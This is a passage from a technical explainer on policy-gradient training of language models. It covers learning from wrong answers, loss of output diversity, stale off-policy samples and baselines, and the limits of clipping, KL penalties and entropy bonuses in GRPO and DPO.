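Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic that Ren and Sutherland used for the squeezing effect. But unlike many rejected responses in DPO, a wrong answer that the model has just produced usually consists of fairly likely tokens. Lowering their probability frees more of it for plausible alternatives, some of which are right. The method therefore relies on the model's existing abilities, and Zhu and colleagues note that their Qwen models were already unusually strong at mathematics.

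The two halves have the same objective. The probabilities of all right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers is the same as raising it for right ones. With unlimited fresh samples and plain gradient steps, both copies would have developed identically, so the large difference between the two halves must come from how training approximates that objective.

One likely source is noise. Training only on right answers gives them a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Training only on wrong answers gives 0 and −1 instead, so every reward is lower by 1. Choshen and colleagues found that a constant reward sharpened their translation model, although its average effect is zero. A constant penalty should do the opposite and flatten the distribution. This fits what Zhu and colleagues measured. The entropy of the model's predictions fell quickly with right answers only, stayed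 close to its original level with wrong answers only, and fell more gradually with GRPO. They also made several updates on each batch, so the samples were slightly stale and a constant reward no longer averaged out.

Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on mistakes alone, but not when right answers were given a weight of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues also separated the upward and downward pushes during ordinary GRPO training. The upward pushes moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training, and the downward pushes partly offset this without consistently favouring any particular answers. The researchers suggest that the downward pushes keep the model exploring.

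### Less likely and less varied

Zhu and colleagues' results concern diversity, while Deng and colleagues measured likelihood, and a model can lose either one without losing the other. For example, suppose a question has two right answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and each output has its own score. The average policy-gradient step raises the first answer's score by 0.18 and the second's by 0.06. Both answers become more likely, but the gap between them widens, and the model may eventually stop producing the second.

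That calculation includes every possible output, but this cannot prevent a loss of diversity. Expected reward depends only on the total probability of right answers, so it is the same whether that probability is all on one solution or spread over twenty. Conversely, in the one-update test of Deng and colleagues, right answers could lose likelihood to other right answers, which would be harmless.

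### When the samples are stale

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, and checking them can take minutes or hours, so developers often reuse old samples. The policy gradient's guarantee then no longer holds, because it depends on sampling from the current model. In on-policy training, the model rarely produces a wrong answer once it has become unlikely, so training stops pushing it down. A stored dataset keeps presenting the same wrong answer, and the objective improves without limit as that answer's log-probability falls towards minus infinity.

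*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows what this does to a real model. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, then trained it on them in a single pass, with rewards of 1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its solutions were degenerate and did not state an answer in the required form. DPO remained stable on the same data.

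The paper's own method, TOPR, always gives right answers full weight. It weights a wrong answer by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, capped at 1. If each token of a 200-token wrong answer has become 1% less likely, the ratio is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the push to make that answer less likely has lost 87% of its strength. TOPR scored higher than both DPO and training on right answers alone.

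Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep the weights constant and change the baseline. On stale samples the baseline no longer averages out, and it even determines where training ends. They prove this for models in which each output has its own score. In the following example, the old model gave two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, so its mean reward was 0.5. Training on its samples until nothing changes leads to these probabilities:

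| Baseline | First right answer | Second right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline reaches the mean reward of the model that generated the samples, the trained model ends up giving only one answer. With a higher baseline, that answer can be wrong. If the current model already gives the second wrong answer a probability of 0.9, a baseline of 0.8 raises that probability further, because the old samples seldom contain this answer and training sharply lowers the probability of the other wrong answer, which leaves more for this one. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, which on average equals the mean reward of the model that generated the samples, so with stale samples GRPO is right at the threshold where only one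 answer remains.

Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline somewhat below the mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this is a form of smoothing. If the baseline drops by δ, each answer's term in the objective becomes

(r − mean) × log π(y) + δ × log π(y)

The second part is the likelihood of the sampled answers, weighted by δ. It includes both wrong and right answers, so it keeps the model close to its older version rather than moving it toward correct solutions. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way.

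Le Roux and colleagues found that TOPR did best when right answers made up only 10% to 20% of the effective training data, and noticeably worse when they made up more than half. If half the samples are right, reaching 10% takes a baseline of 0.8, well above the mean reward of 0. TOPR can safely use many wrong answers because it reduces the weight of each one as it becomes unlikely. Arnal and colleagues' method doesn't do this and needs the lower baseline, which is why the two groups' conclusions about the balance of right and wrong answers look opposed.

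*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the lower baseline with GRPO on stale samples. The average over seven mathematics tests rose from 46.4 to 48.4. Scores rose on four tests, including GSM8K (80.4 to 85.8), but fell on the three sets of competition problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the samples while keeping the loss fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers and changed how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote them. For comparison they ran GRPO with fresh samples at every step. The last column gives the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval after separate training on everyday requests, with GPT-4o as judge:

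| Loss | Updates of the answering model | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% |
| DPO | never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | too unstable |
| DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
| DPO | every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% |

Refreshing the answers mattered far more than the choice between pairs and groups. In mathematics, answers up to 100 steps old did as well as fresh ones. For everyday requests, a full pass over the 1,000 prompts took only 32 steps, and 100 steps between refreshes was too long.

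DPO allows both answers in a pair to become less likely, but with regular updates this caused no visible harm. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers did not fall much, and adding a cross-entropy loss on those answers did not help. Comparing every right answer in a group with every wrong one did not help either.

In the runs with regular updates, the entropy of the model's predictions on mathematics fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO. It seemed stable in offline DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues could measure it there only on the old answers, which may have hidden a fall. Some online DPO runs also produced shorter and shorter answers and lost accuracy, more often when training was fast and the reference model stayed fixed.

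### What the usual remedies constrain

Clipping limits the reuse of samples. For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing up tokens in right answers once their ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing down tokens in wrong answers once their ratio falls below 0.8. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Tokens that were not in the samples have no ratio, so clipping does not apply to them. A clipped token's probability can still change when updates on other tokens change the shared parameters.

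Clipping is therefore a weak limit on how far the whole model moves. *OR Else* (2026) reports runs that trained for four passes over each batch of answers. With group-relative advantages, the trained model ended up about ten times as far from the model that wrote the answers as it did with advantages from a learned estimate of future reward. Replacing clipping with a loss whose gradient also fades to zero did not remove the drift, and the paper does not establish what caused it.

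Clipping can also stop training too early. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO takes its clipping from, made little progress on Le Roux and colleagues' stored samples because most samples soon left the permitted range. In the formula they give, the ratio applies to the whole answer, so a 200-token answer reaches the limit when the probability of each token has changed by about 0.1%. GRPO limits each token separately, which allows much more change.

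A KL penalty towards the reference model also applies to outputs that no group contains, but it is usually weak. Zhu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO, and many developers omit the penalty in reasoning tasks. If two right answers are equally likely under the reference model and training eliminates one of them, the penalty is 0.001 × log 2, or 0.0007, which is far too little to preserve diversity when a right answer earns a reward of 1.

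An entropy bonus directly rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly across tokens. Zhu and colleagues derive that it lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely than average and raises that of the others, whether they are right or wrong. It therefore counteracts a loss of diversity, but it can also take probability from a correct next step about which the model is rightly confident. Lanchantin and colleagues tried bonuses of several sizes but could not keep the entropy stable.

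The likelihood of right answers, the classic smoothing term, adds little here. If the right answers are fresh samples from the model, the average gradient of this term is again the gradient of the expected reward. The term therefore makes the average step larger without adding a new constraint, and its noise sharpens the distribution, as in training on right answers alone. The term can have a different effect if the right answers come from elsewhere, such as a textbook or an older model, because it then raises the probability of solutions that the current model would rarely sample.
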